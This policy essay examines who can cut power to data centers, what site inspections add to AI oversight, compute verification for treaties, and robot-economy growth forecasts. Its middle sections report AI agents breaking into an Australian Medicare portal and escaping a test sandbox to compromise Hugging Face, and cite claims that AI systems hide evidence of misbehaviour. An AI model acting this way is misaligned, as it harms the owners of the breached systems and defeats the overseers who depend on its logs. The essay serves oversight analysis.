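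The companies that owned and equipped these data centers had decided in advance when the buildings would disconnect from the grid, and the grid's operators hadn't expected it. The sensitive settings worked as the owners intended that evening, and the owners had a good reason for them. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that switching to batteries costs an owner nothing, while losing a rack is very expensive.

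It happened again on July 22, 2026, on a larger scale. A line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which drove more data centers off the grid. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, saw total demand fall by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8 percent. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, though the grid stayed stable.

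Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centers and similar customers. The first standards are due by December 31, 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the rules on staying connected through brief disturbances until 2027. Texas moved faster, approving such rules in July (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*), and they took effect on August 1.

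These rules give public bodies some control over settings that owners used to choose alone, but they are meant to keep data centers connected to the grid. Regulators have had more trouble with data centers that disconnect without warning than with any that refuse to disconnect.

### Who can give the order?

When electricity runs short, a grid operator can order utilities to cut off customers so that the whole system doesn't collapse. A utility can also disconnect a customer for unpaid bills, breach of contract or dangerous equipment, usually with notice unless the danger is immediate. Fire and building officials can usually have the power cut to remove an immediate hazard to life or property.

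Environmental regulators can act against equipment that pollutes, such as generators and turbines. They mostly use permits, fines and lawsuits, which take months or years. The Clean Air Act also lets the EPA issue its own emergency order if pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger and going to court would take too long. The order generally lasts up to 60 days.

A court can stop almost anything at a data center, including the servers, but someone has to bring a case and show that the owner is breaking the law or probably is. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, or within hours in an emergency, but will also weigh the harm a shutdown would do, which could be great if many people use the data center.

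The US government has no general power to switch off a private data center. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run in an emergency, to keep electricity flowing. In January 2026, during a winter storm, the Department of Energy used this power to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers. An old communications law allows the president to close "wire communication" facilities in a war or under threat of one, but nobody has tested whether that includes a data center. Without a law to rely on, a president would be in a weak position, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

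Each of these powers depends on a particular problem, such as a power shortage, an unpaid bill, a fire hazard or illegal pollution. An official worried about what the computers were doing would have to find another kind of violation or persuade a court that the computing itself was illegal. Orders against an AI model, which may run in many buildings at once, raise separate questions.

### What Texas can switch off

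Texas has unusually detailed rules for cutting off data centers. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, contains several powers that cover different sites.

The law's connection standards apply to customers that ask for a new or larger grid connection where the site's total demand would exceed 75 MW, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission can lower. If such a site has backup generators that can supply at least half of its demand, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, can have the utility order the site to run them or reduce its demand in an emergency. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves available on the market. The law calls for "reasonable notice" but doesn't specify a number of hours.

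Another provision covers customers of any size that connect directly to transmission lines after December 31, 2025, except certain industrial customers and critical gas facilities. Before such a customer connects, the utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the customer off during ordered blackouts. Utilities usually carry out these blackouts by switching off neighborhood circuits, which don't supply these customers. The law sets no notice period, and the utility is expected only to coordinate with the customer where feasible.

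The law guarantees 24 hours' notice to sites in a voluntary program that will pay customers of at least 75 MW to reduce their demand before an expected emergency.

The physical switches are the most advanced part of the system. ERCOT (2025) requires breakers that can disconnect a large customer without interrupting the transmission lines and that the transmission operator can control remotely. If the data center shares a site with a power plant, the company that represents the plant in ERCOT's market directs the breakers instead.

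The procedures for using these powers have taken longer. In August, ERCOT had not yet begun to write the requirement for utilities' blackout procedures and was waiting for direction from the commission, according to its status report *89th Legislative Session* (2026). On September 18, the commission adopted the connection standards after removing a nonrefundable fee and extending some deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). The rules for calling on backup generators were still drafts that month. ERCOT invited companies to discuss them on October 6 (*Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments*, 2026).

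The commission and ERCOT have also asked lawmakers to expand their powers, Weber (2026) reported in July in *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*. Their recommendations include requiring data centers to register with the state, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. Apparently the state doesn't yet have accurate information about all the sites it might need to cut off.

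Texas has acted more forcefully against data centers that are still waiting for power. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process and said that none could move forward until it was complete. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) puts the requests for new connections at more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record demand, with data centers making up about 90 percent. Developers also have to disclose who owns and controls each project. Refusing a connection is a much easier decision than disconnecting a data center that people already use, because it doesn't interrupt anyone's service.

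### The 30-minute rule

An early test of the law involved a 260 MW AI data center that the developer Crusoe planned next to a wind farm. It was the second data center at the site, and together the two would use about twice as much power as the wind farm could produce. Crusoe and the future operator argued that the new one shouldn't have to shut off completely in an emergency, because the first already had to.

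The commission disagreed, and its July 2026 order requires the data center to be able to drop its full demand within 30 minutes without payment, by opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". Utility Dive quotes Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, who said such a project "now essentially requires full backup capacity", meaning enough to run without the grid for a meaningful period. He called this an untested assumption, but it makes sense. A company that expects ERCOT to cut it off has a strong reason to prepare.

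If Talley is right, the state's power to disconnect data centers will lead their owners to make them better at running without the grid. That suits the purpose of Senate Bill 6, which is to free up electricity for everyone else in an emergency. An owner can comply fully with the backup provision by starting the generators, even if every server keeps running.

Air pollution rules could limit how long the generators can run. Senate Bill 6 does not allow anyone to break emissions limits. But another Texas law from 2025 lets the state's environmental regulator waive enforcement against power plants and backup generators for a period ERCOT requests during a grid emergency. The waiver is reasonable if the alternative is a blackout in freezing weather, but it removes the main legal limit on the generators when they matter most.

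### Data centers with their own power plants

A grid connection can take years, so some developers, such as those behind the Stratos project in Utah, plan to generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. Many of these sites will still have a grid connection for backup or get one later. The duties in Senate Bill 6 apply to customers who connect to the grid, so they don't cover a site that never connects, and ERCOT has no utility breaker to open there.

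Several states have reduced their oversight of companies that could power data centers. A 2025 New Hampshire law exempts electricity suppliers from utility regulation if they stay off the grid. Utah created a similar option for very large customers the same year, and West Virginia limits its utility commission's authority over power plants in special districts that can serve data centers. Without these exemptions, a company that sells power to a data center next door might count as a public utility, and the state could then review its plans, prices and terms of service.

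There is a good argument for the exemptions. States regulate utilities mainly because households can't choose another supplier and may have to pay for the utility's mistakes. A technology company that buys from a private plant can protect its own interests, and if the plant fails, nobody else loses power or gets the bill. An off-grid data center also can't cause a disturbance like the one in Virginia.

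When a site is exempt from utility regulation, the public loses a regulator that already knows the site, has engineers on its staff and can impose conditions. The site is still subject to pollution rules, fire codes and the authority of the courts.

The site still depends on its fuel supplier. A 1 GW gas plant burns nearly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, far more than a developer could easily store, so the plant needs a constant supply from a pipeline. Like a utility, the pipeline company can reduce deliveries during a shortage or if the customer breaks its contract, and regulators generally require it to supply homes and hospitals before industrial customers.

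Air permits matter much more at data centers that generate their own power than at ordinary ones. A grid-powered site may run its generators for only a few dozen hours a year, but a self-powered site burns fuel all the time, so a regulator who stops the turbines also shuts down the computers. Stopping them can take a long time. In Memphis and Southaven, regulators initially decided that the company needed no permit for its turbines.

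### Two sites compared

Suppose two 300 MW data centers open in Texas in 2027. One uses the grid and has diesel generators with fuel for two days. The other burns gas from a pipeline and has no grid connection. The times in the table are rough estimates, except the 30 minutes, which comes from the commission's order on the Crusoe project.

| Who acts | Legal ground | Grid-powered site | Self-powered site |
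|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ownership | Minutes | Minutes |
| ERCOT, through the utility | Grid emergency | Up to 30 minutes, but the servers can continue on diesel | No connection to cut |
| Electricity or gas supplier | Danger, unpaid bills, breach of contract, shortage | At once if there is danger, otherwise days or weeks, but the servers can continue on diesel | Same timing, and the servers stop soon after the gas does |
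| Fire or building official | Immediate hazard | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours |
| Air regulator | Permit violation or dangerous pollution | Can stop the generators but not the use of grid power | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years |
| Court | Proven or likely violation of the law | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one |
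| National government | A specific law | Untested | Untested |

ERCOT can disconnect the grid-powered site in half an hour, but its servers would keep running on diesel generators. To stop them before the fuel runs out, a court or another official would also have to act against the generators. No public body can cut power to the self-powered site as quickly in a grid emergency, but a single order against its gas plant would shut down all its servers.

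Leaving the grid therefore reduces the public's power to stop a data center less than one might expect. The public mainly loses speed and routine contact. A utility and a grid operator deal with their customers every day and have control rooms that can act at any hour, while a court or an air regulator usually acts only after a complaint, and the owner can appeal.

### When the work moves, or can't stop

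Even a complete shutdown of one data center may not stop its work. Many online services run in several places, so users may notice only a short interruption when one site fails. Moving a large training run is harder, because it needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and few sites have that many free. The main American markets have hardly any vacant space, so a company that lost a big campus might have to stop other work to make room. It could still resume training within days if it had saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere. If the work moved from Texas to Ohio, a Texas official would have no authority over the new site, although a court order addressed to the company could apply to both.

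Some data centers rent space to many companies, so a hospital's records or a bank's payment system may be in the same building as the computers that worry the authorities, and those customers can't easily move. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public services offline, including postal banking, mostly because officials switched systems off as a precaution. Some services took weeks to return.

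Senate Bill 6 does not exempt a data center just because hospitals depend on it, though backup generators would normally keep the hospitals' systems running during a short emergency. A shutdown meant to stop the computing would have to include the generators. The hospitals would then need time to move their systems first, and the owner could use that time to move everything else.

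## What does physical access add to the oversight of autonomous AI?

An official who can cut off a data center still needs a reason to do it. She can spot a fire hazard or an unpermitted turbine by visiting the site, but she needs the company's records to find out whether an AI agent has misbehaved, even if she is standing next to the computers it runs on.

Outsiders can learn about AI computing by visiting a site, measuring it from a distance, or getting access to the models, staff and logs (records of what a system received and did).

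On a visit, an inspector can count the racks, open a few, and read the type and serial number of the chips inside. She can attach her own meter to the power supply. She can also follow the cables to see whether the chips have links fast enough to train one large model together, and how many fiber lines leave the building. Learning who holds the hardware is harder, because the tenants' names are in contracts that the owner probably keeps elsewhere.

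Researchers can learn a site's power use and infer its number of chips from satellite images or a utility's meter, but they can't see the network inside.

Only the models, logs and staff can reveal which model was running, what instructions an agent had and which commands it sent.

| Question | Visit to the site | Remote measurement | Models, logs and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips, and of what type? | Yes, by counting and reading serial numbers | Rough estimate of the number | Yes, if the inventory is honest |
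| How much power do they use? | Yes, with a meter | Good estimate, or exact from the utility | Yes |
| How do the chips connect to each other and to the outside? | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Who holds the hardware? | Partly | Sometimes, from permits | Yes, from contracts |
| What was an agent told, and what did it do? | No | No | Yes, if the logs are complete |

### Why a visitor can't see an agent

Watching the hardware reveals little about what an agent is doing, because its conduct consists of text and commands. A chip draws about as much power whether the agent is reading health statistics or breaking into the server that stores them. There is also no particular rack to watch, since a large model runs on many chips and handles requests from many users together. The effects of the agent's actions appear elsewhere, on other people's computers.

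The inspector could connect a screen to one of the servers, but she would need the company's passwords and software to make sense of the data. She would then be relying on access to the logs, which she could have read from an office.

A visit can show whether the logs are complete. A company can hand over perfect records for every server on its list, but inspectors have to count the hardware to find out whether the list leaves out a data hall. Investigators can also take disks away, which stops anyone from deleting the evidence on them. Protecting evidence this way may become more important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and that companies should therefore treat the tools that record it as critical to security.

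### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, an AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach happened during training, and that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

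It was late morning on a Thursday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so plenty of people were presumably at work, but the company seems to have noticed nothing for weeks. Its security team had written up the incident by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

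The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency.

A right to enter the server hall would not have shortened any of this. An Australian inspector has no authority over a building in another country, and one standing in the right hall at the time would have seen racks of computers working normally. The agent would have got into the portal whether the hall was full of technicians or empty. This counts against the argument about buildings, because the people who could have caught the agent were those reading logs, who don't work among the racks.

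The logs existed, because OpenAI found the breach in them, but it seems to have looked only after another incident. On July 21, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the company reported that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dates its discovery of the Australian breach to after that incident.

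A duty to report could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the intrusion. To shorten those, OpenAI would have had to check its logs routinely and much sooner. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. Services Australia apparently hadn't detected the intrusion either, since its staff spent several days in September confirming that the portal had a weakness.

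A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a prompt report either. Australian agencies already have to notify the privacy regulator of serious breaches of personal data. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that Services Australia made 165 such notifications over seven years, 117 of them 50 or more days after it learned of the incident. OpenAI took 29 days or somewhat more, which was quicker than most of those notifications.

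Australia plans an AI safety regulator that would enforce standards on companies with the most advanced models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would require security controls at every stage of a model's development, and rapid notification when a model acts against its developer's intentions. Covering development is important because the agent in the breach was never a public product. The government has not yet specified the penalties, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing law.

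Inspecting the network connection could, in principle, have made a difference. If a company promises to test a model on computers with no outside connection, an inspector can follow the cables to check. That might be useful for tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face incident, where the agent was supposed to stay inside the test environment. It would not have applied to the Medicare agent if, as seems likely, OpenAI had given it internet access for its research.

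### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began giving outsiders access that would help with such cases. Anthropic announced in October that it had given a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

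These embedded assessors, as OpenAI calls its own, are physically present in an office. They need to be near the people who train the models and the secure computers that hold the records, so visiting a server hall would add little.

Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can, however, require redactions. In the first big report under the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

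Readers of the report therefore learn what METR concluded and how much of the basis for it is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This limitation matters because METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public still learns a lot more from this report than it would from a company's own.

OpenAI signed up four organizations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as a pilot, and each has a limited assignment:

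- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that control them.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behavior such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
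- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's first assignment is most similar to the Medicare case because it includes failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed, but it covers only one training run.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of the restrictions on what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

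OpenAI's rule about conversations removes part of the benefit of having assessors on site. A factory worker is free to tell a safety inspector what she has seen. An OpenAI researcher can also tell an assessor which test worries her, but if nothing in writing supports her, the public will hear about it only with the company's cooperation. OpenAI has some reason for the rule, since a remark over lunch may be wrong, but assessors could address that by clearly labeling evidence that comes only from conversation.

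Publication can also be slow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before they become public. Security researchers usually give companies this time because attackers can exploit an unfixed weakness. That reason is much weaker if the finding is that a company ignored a warning.

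OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but he praises the choice of assessors and thinks the program plausibly meets OpenAI's more modest commitment under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government. He seems right about both commitments. Evaluators also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports.

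Short visits with good access have already produced results. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both times, they found new vulnerabilities that a fire marshal or building inspector would have missed.

All of this access depends on the companies' consent. Unlike the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, the assessors have no legal right to be there, and Anthropic and OpenAI could end the arrangements by not renewing them. METR also gets free access to models from the companies it assesses, but needing their permission probably threatens its independence more.

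### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials some of the access that METR and the others have to negotiate. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and information from the company. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows it to request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". The Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

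The EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no right to enter premises, but other EU laws do. Under the Digital Services Act, Commission officials may inspect the premises of the largest online platforms, copy their records and require explanations of their algorithms. Competition officials can also seal rooms.

The Commission may also be able to gain entry under Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024. If a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, the article gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product. These powers, listed in a 2019 regulation on product safety, include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. The Commission could probably use them to enter an office or a data center while investigating ChatGPT, but it would have a harder time using them for a model that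 OpenAI had never released.

The Commission gains little from entering a company's premises to investigate an agent's conduct, because it can demand the model and the records. Entry would help if it suspected the company of hiding or destroying those records, which is why competition inspectors arrive without warning. A lack of expertise may limit the Commission more than a lack of access. METR provides technical assistance to the AI Office, so the Commission and the companies draw on some of the same people.

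The AI Act also requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from August 12, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 17, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI could argue that this covers an internal training run.

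### Verifying an international agreement

Physical access would be much more useful for checking an agreement between countries. If several governments agreed to limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, each would want evidence that the others were complying, but none would want foreign inspectors reading its companies' code. Inspectors would mostly need to know how many chips a country has and how heavily it uses them, and they can investigate both without seeing any model.

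Proposals to oversee AI through its hardware usually begin with a register of advanced AI chips. Chip makers would record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped one. It makes this more practical that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of these chips.

Inspectors would then visit sites and compare the chips with the register. They wouldn't have to check them all. If a share m of the registered chips is missing and an inspector checks n chips at random, her chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

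1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 2 percent of a site's registered chips are missing, an inspector who checks 150 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, and the size of the site hardly affects how many she needs to check. To find unregistered chips, she could look for racks that aren't on the register, or for more power use than the registered chips can explain, but only at sites she knows about. To find secret sites, governments would need satellites, customs records and informants.

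Measurement would continue between visits. For example, the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The test is crude, but it could show that a chip registered in Texas is not in Asia.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which inspectors could check later. The company would keep records of its training runs and use them to prove how it had produced the model in the snapshot. Inspectors could then learn something about what the chips had been doing, as well as how many there were. But the chips would have to remain trustworthy while held by a government that might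 want to tamper with them.

Arms control offers precedents for most of the physical part of oversight. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia gave each missile a unique identifier and allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant may cover sensitive equipment during an inspection. But New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Inspectors need continuing permission from the country they are inspecting, much as METR needs it from Anthropic.

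### What could an inspector conclude from chips and energy?

Suppose the register lists 50,000 chips at a site, and the inspector's sample turns up none missing. Each chip can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second and uses about 2 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the surrounding hardware. Her meter shows that the computers used 54,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. At full load they would have used

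50,000 × 2 kW × 720 hours = 72,000 MWh

so they ran at 75 percent of full power. Idle chips use power too. If an idle chip draws 30 percent as much as a busy one, the share of time b that the chips were busy follows from

0.3 + 0.7b = 0.75

which gives about 64 percent. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the site could have done at most

50,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million × 0.64 ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

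Chips spend much of their busy time waiting for data, so a site runs below its theoretical speed. If this site achieved 20 to 50 percent of that speed, a plausible range for large training runs, it did between 4 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

Efficiency is the main source of error. Its range makes the highest estimate 2.5 times the lowest, and the meter can't narrow it, because a chip that is waiting for data may use almost as much power as one that is calculating. The number format adds to the uncertainty, because many chips can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers. The other sources of error are smaller. The meter should be accurate to about 1 percent, and the sample makes it unlikely that many chips are missing. Assuming that idle chips use 20 or 40 percent of full power, instead of 30, changes the estimate by less than 10 percent.

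The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the estimated rates, this site could perform that many operations in three to seven days. If the owner claimed to have trained only small models that month, the inspector would have good grounds to ask what used the rest of the energy.

The owner might answer that the chips were serving customers, and she couldn't disprove it with a monthly total. More detailed measurements might help, because thousands of chips in a large training run calculate and pause together, so their power use can swing within seconds, while the load from millions of separate users tends to be smoother. But operators have started to even out these swings to protect the grid, and some training looks much like serving users. To settle it, she would need the logs, or a chip that kept its own records, as Shavit proposed.

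### Are large data centers easier to govern than software?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing hardware is the most practical part of AI for governments to regulate. Outsiders can detect it, because big data centers are visible and use enormous amounts of power. Governments can count chips, and can deny them to someone because each chip can be in only one place. Very few companies supply them. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so a thief could carry it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

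Physical infrastructure can also make AI easier to control. If AI has to run in a few huge sites that cost tens of billions of dollars each, people can inspect those sites and cut their power. An AI that ran equally well on any laptop would need no fences or exclusion zones, but it would be much harder to control. This mostly helps national governments, however. A county can't track chips through customs or sign a treaty, and its residents may not know what a nearby site does, even if the national government monitors it closely.

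Sastry, Heim and colleagues themselves warn that governments could abuse control over computing. Hardware could also become a weaker basis for regulation as developers learn to do more with less of it. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, six halvings would reduce the power needed for training that now takes a 1 GW site to about 16 MW, less than half the power of a typical data center building in Virginia. Developers can also spread training across several data centers, as Google did with one of its Gemini models in 2023.

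The largest sites would still matter despite these trends, because the most capable models would probably still need them, and a government that watched those sites would have some warning before others could afford to copy the results. This would let it monitor the development of AI but not the behavior of particular agents. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal used such a small share of OpenAI's computing that nobody could have detected it from an electricity meter.

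## Could a machine-built economy crowd people out, and could that be reversed?

People still build and repair almost every data center and automated factory, so the supply of workers limits how fast these sites can spread. Some researchers expect that limit to disappear once robots can build more robots. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines will outbid people for land and energy, which might then happen within years rather than generations. No such economy exists, so any growth rate given for one is a forecast.

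### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for growth that feeds on itself, as robot factories build more and better robot factories. They set out the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a machine-built economy to begin with human workers. People doing manual jobs would wear phones or other sensors so that an AI system could watch them and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double each worker's output and that better-run companies would then triple it. Former office workers moving into manual jobs would double total output again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. The gain comes only once, because a person can only work so fast.

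Robots would gradually take over the physical work. No robot would need to copy itself, since one factory could make parts for the machines in another. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots did all the work with today's technology:

- American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. That capital could therefore reproduce itself in about two years, or in one year or less if AI ran the factories much better than people do.
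- A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories to make the robots would stretch this to a year or two, and cheap AI engineering would bring it back to about a year.

The main text gives a final doubling time of roughly a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years". Over six years, the number of robots would grow 64-fold if it doubled every year, but only fourfold if it doubled every three years.

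Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience and robots get cheaper. They think the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the population doubles once a year at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. There would be 8 times as many robots after three years, 64 times as many after four and a half, and 512 times as many after five and a quarter.

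Eventually the machines would shrink, perhaps to the scale of atoms, because small things take less time to build. Doublings might then take days or weeks. The evidence for this comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence and says that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult these technologies would be to develop. That seems right, and the forecast of very small machines deserves much less confidence than the forecast of robot factories.

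### Could output double every year?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's machines and buildings. He then replaces the workers with robots and computing, adds the cost of both, and calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if owners reinvested all the output.

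In the technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, his central growth rate is 0.788 a year, with factories running as hard as they would in a national emergency. The doubling time is

ln 2 ÷ 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years

or about ten and a half months. Construction delays lengthen it, though it stays well under two years. Making labor completely free barely shortens it, because robots and chips are a small part of what an economy has to build. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there would be no workers for the extra factories if they saved more.

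Growth would be slower at first because there are few capable robots. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, and each doubling would take closer to two years than one in an economy that gave up fossil fuels.

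Binder calls his assumptions conservative because they include no new technology, but he does assume AI that can do all human cognitive work and robots that can replace every miner, electrician and crane operator. Robots are not yet that capable. Meta's, for example, still have trouble with cables on the floor. Someone who reposted the podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that his analyses show an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

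Chips are another possible bottleneck. Readers of Binder's first installment doubted that manufacturers could double production of the most advanced chips every year, because the equipment is so complex and takes so long to make. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, though he hadn't investigated the question in detail. That reply isn't quite enough, because a component that makes up a small share of the capital can still limit growth if the rest can't work without it.

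Another reader asked who would want all this output if people stayed in control, since nobody buys a car every other day. The best answer in the discussion was that governments in an arms race might build without limit. So the fastest growth depends on rivalry as well as robots, and an agreement between the rivals could slow it. Binder thinks such agreements would be unstable because any country that broke one would become vastly richer within a few years.

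Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weighed nine objections to forecasts of this kind, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Binder has since strengthened the physical side of the case, but hasn't settled how soon robots will be able to do the work or whether governments will let them.

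### When one user keeps doubling

Suppose machines use 1 percent of a fixed electricity supply and double their use every year. They would use 2 percent after one year, 4 percent after two, and 64 percent after six. Hardly anyone would notice for the first few years, but in the seventh year the machines would need more than the entire supply. As their use grows, either the supply has to grow too or other users have to use less.

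The table sets the original supply at 100 units and shows what would be left for everyone else. The last column uses Binder's forecast for electricity and assumes that supply keeps doubling every two years after the sixth year.

| Year | Machines' use | Left if supply is fixed | Left if supply grows 3% a year | Left on Binder's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 97 | 184 |
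| 6 | 64 | 36 | 55 | 336 |
| 7 | 128 | none | none | 438 |
| 10 | 1,024 | none | none | 576 |
| 12 | 4,096 | none | none | none |

Growth of 3 percent a year in the electricity supply makes little difference. On Binder's forecast, after ten years everyone else has more than five times as much electricity as at the start, which supports the reply that a machine economy could increase the supply for people too. But the machines' demand later exceeds the total supply, because it doubles twice as often.

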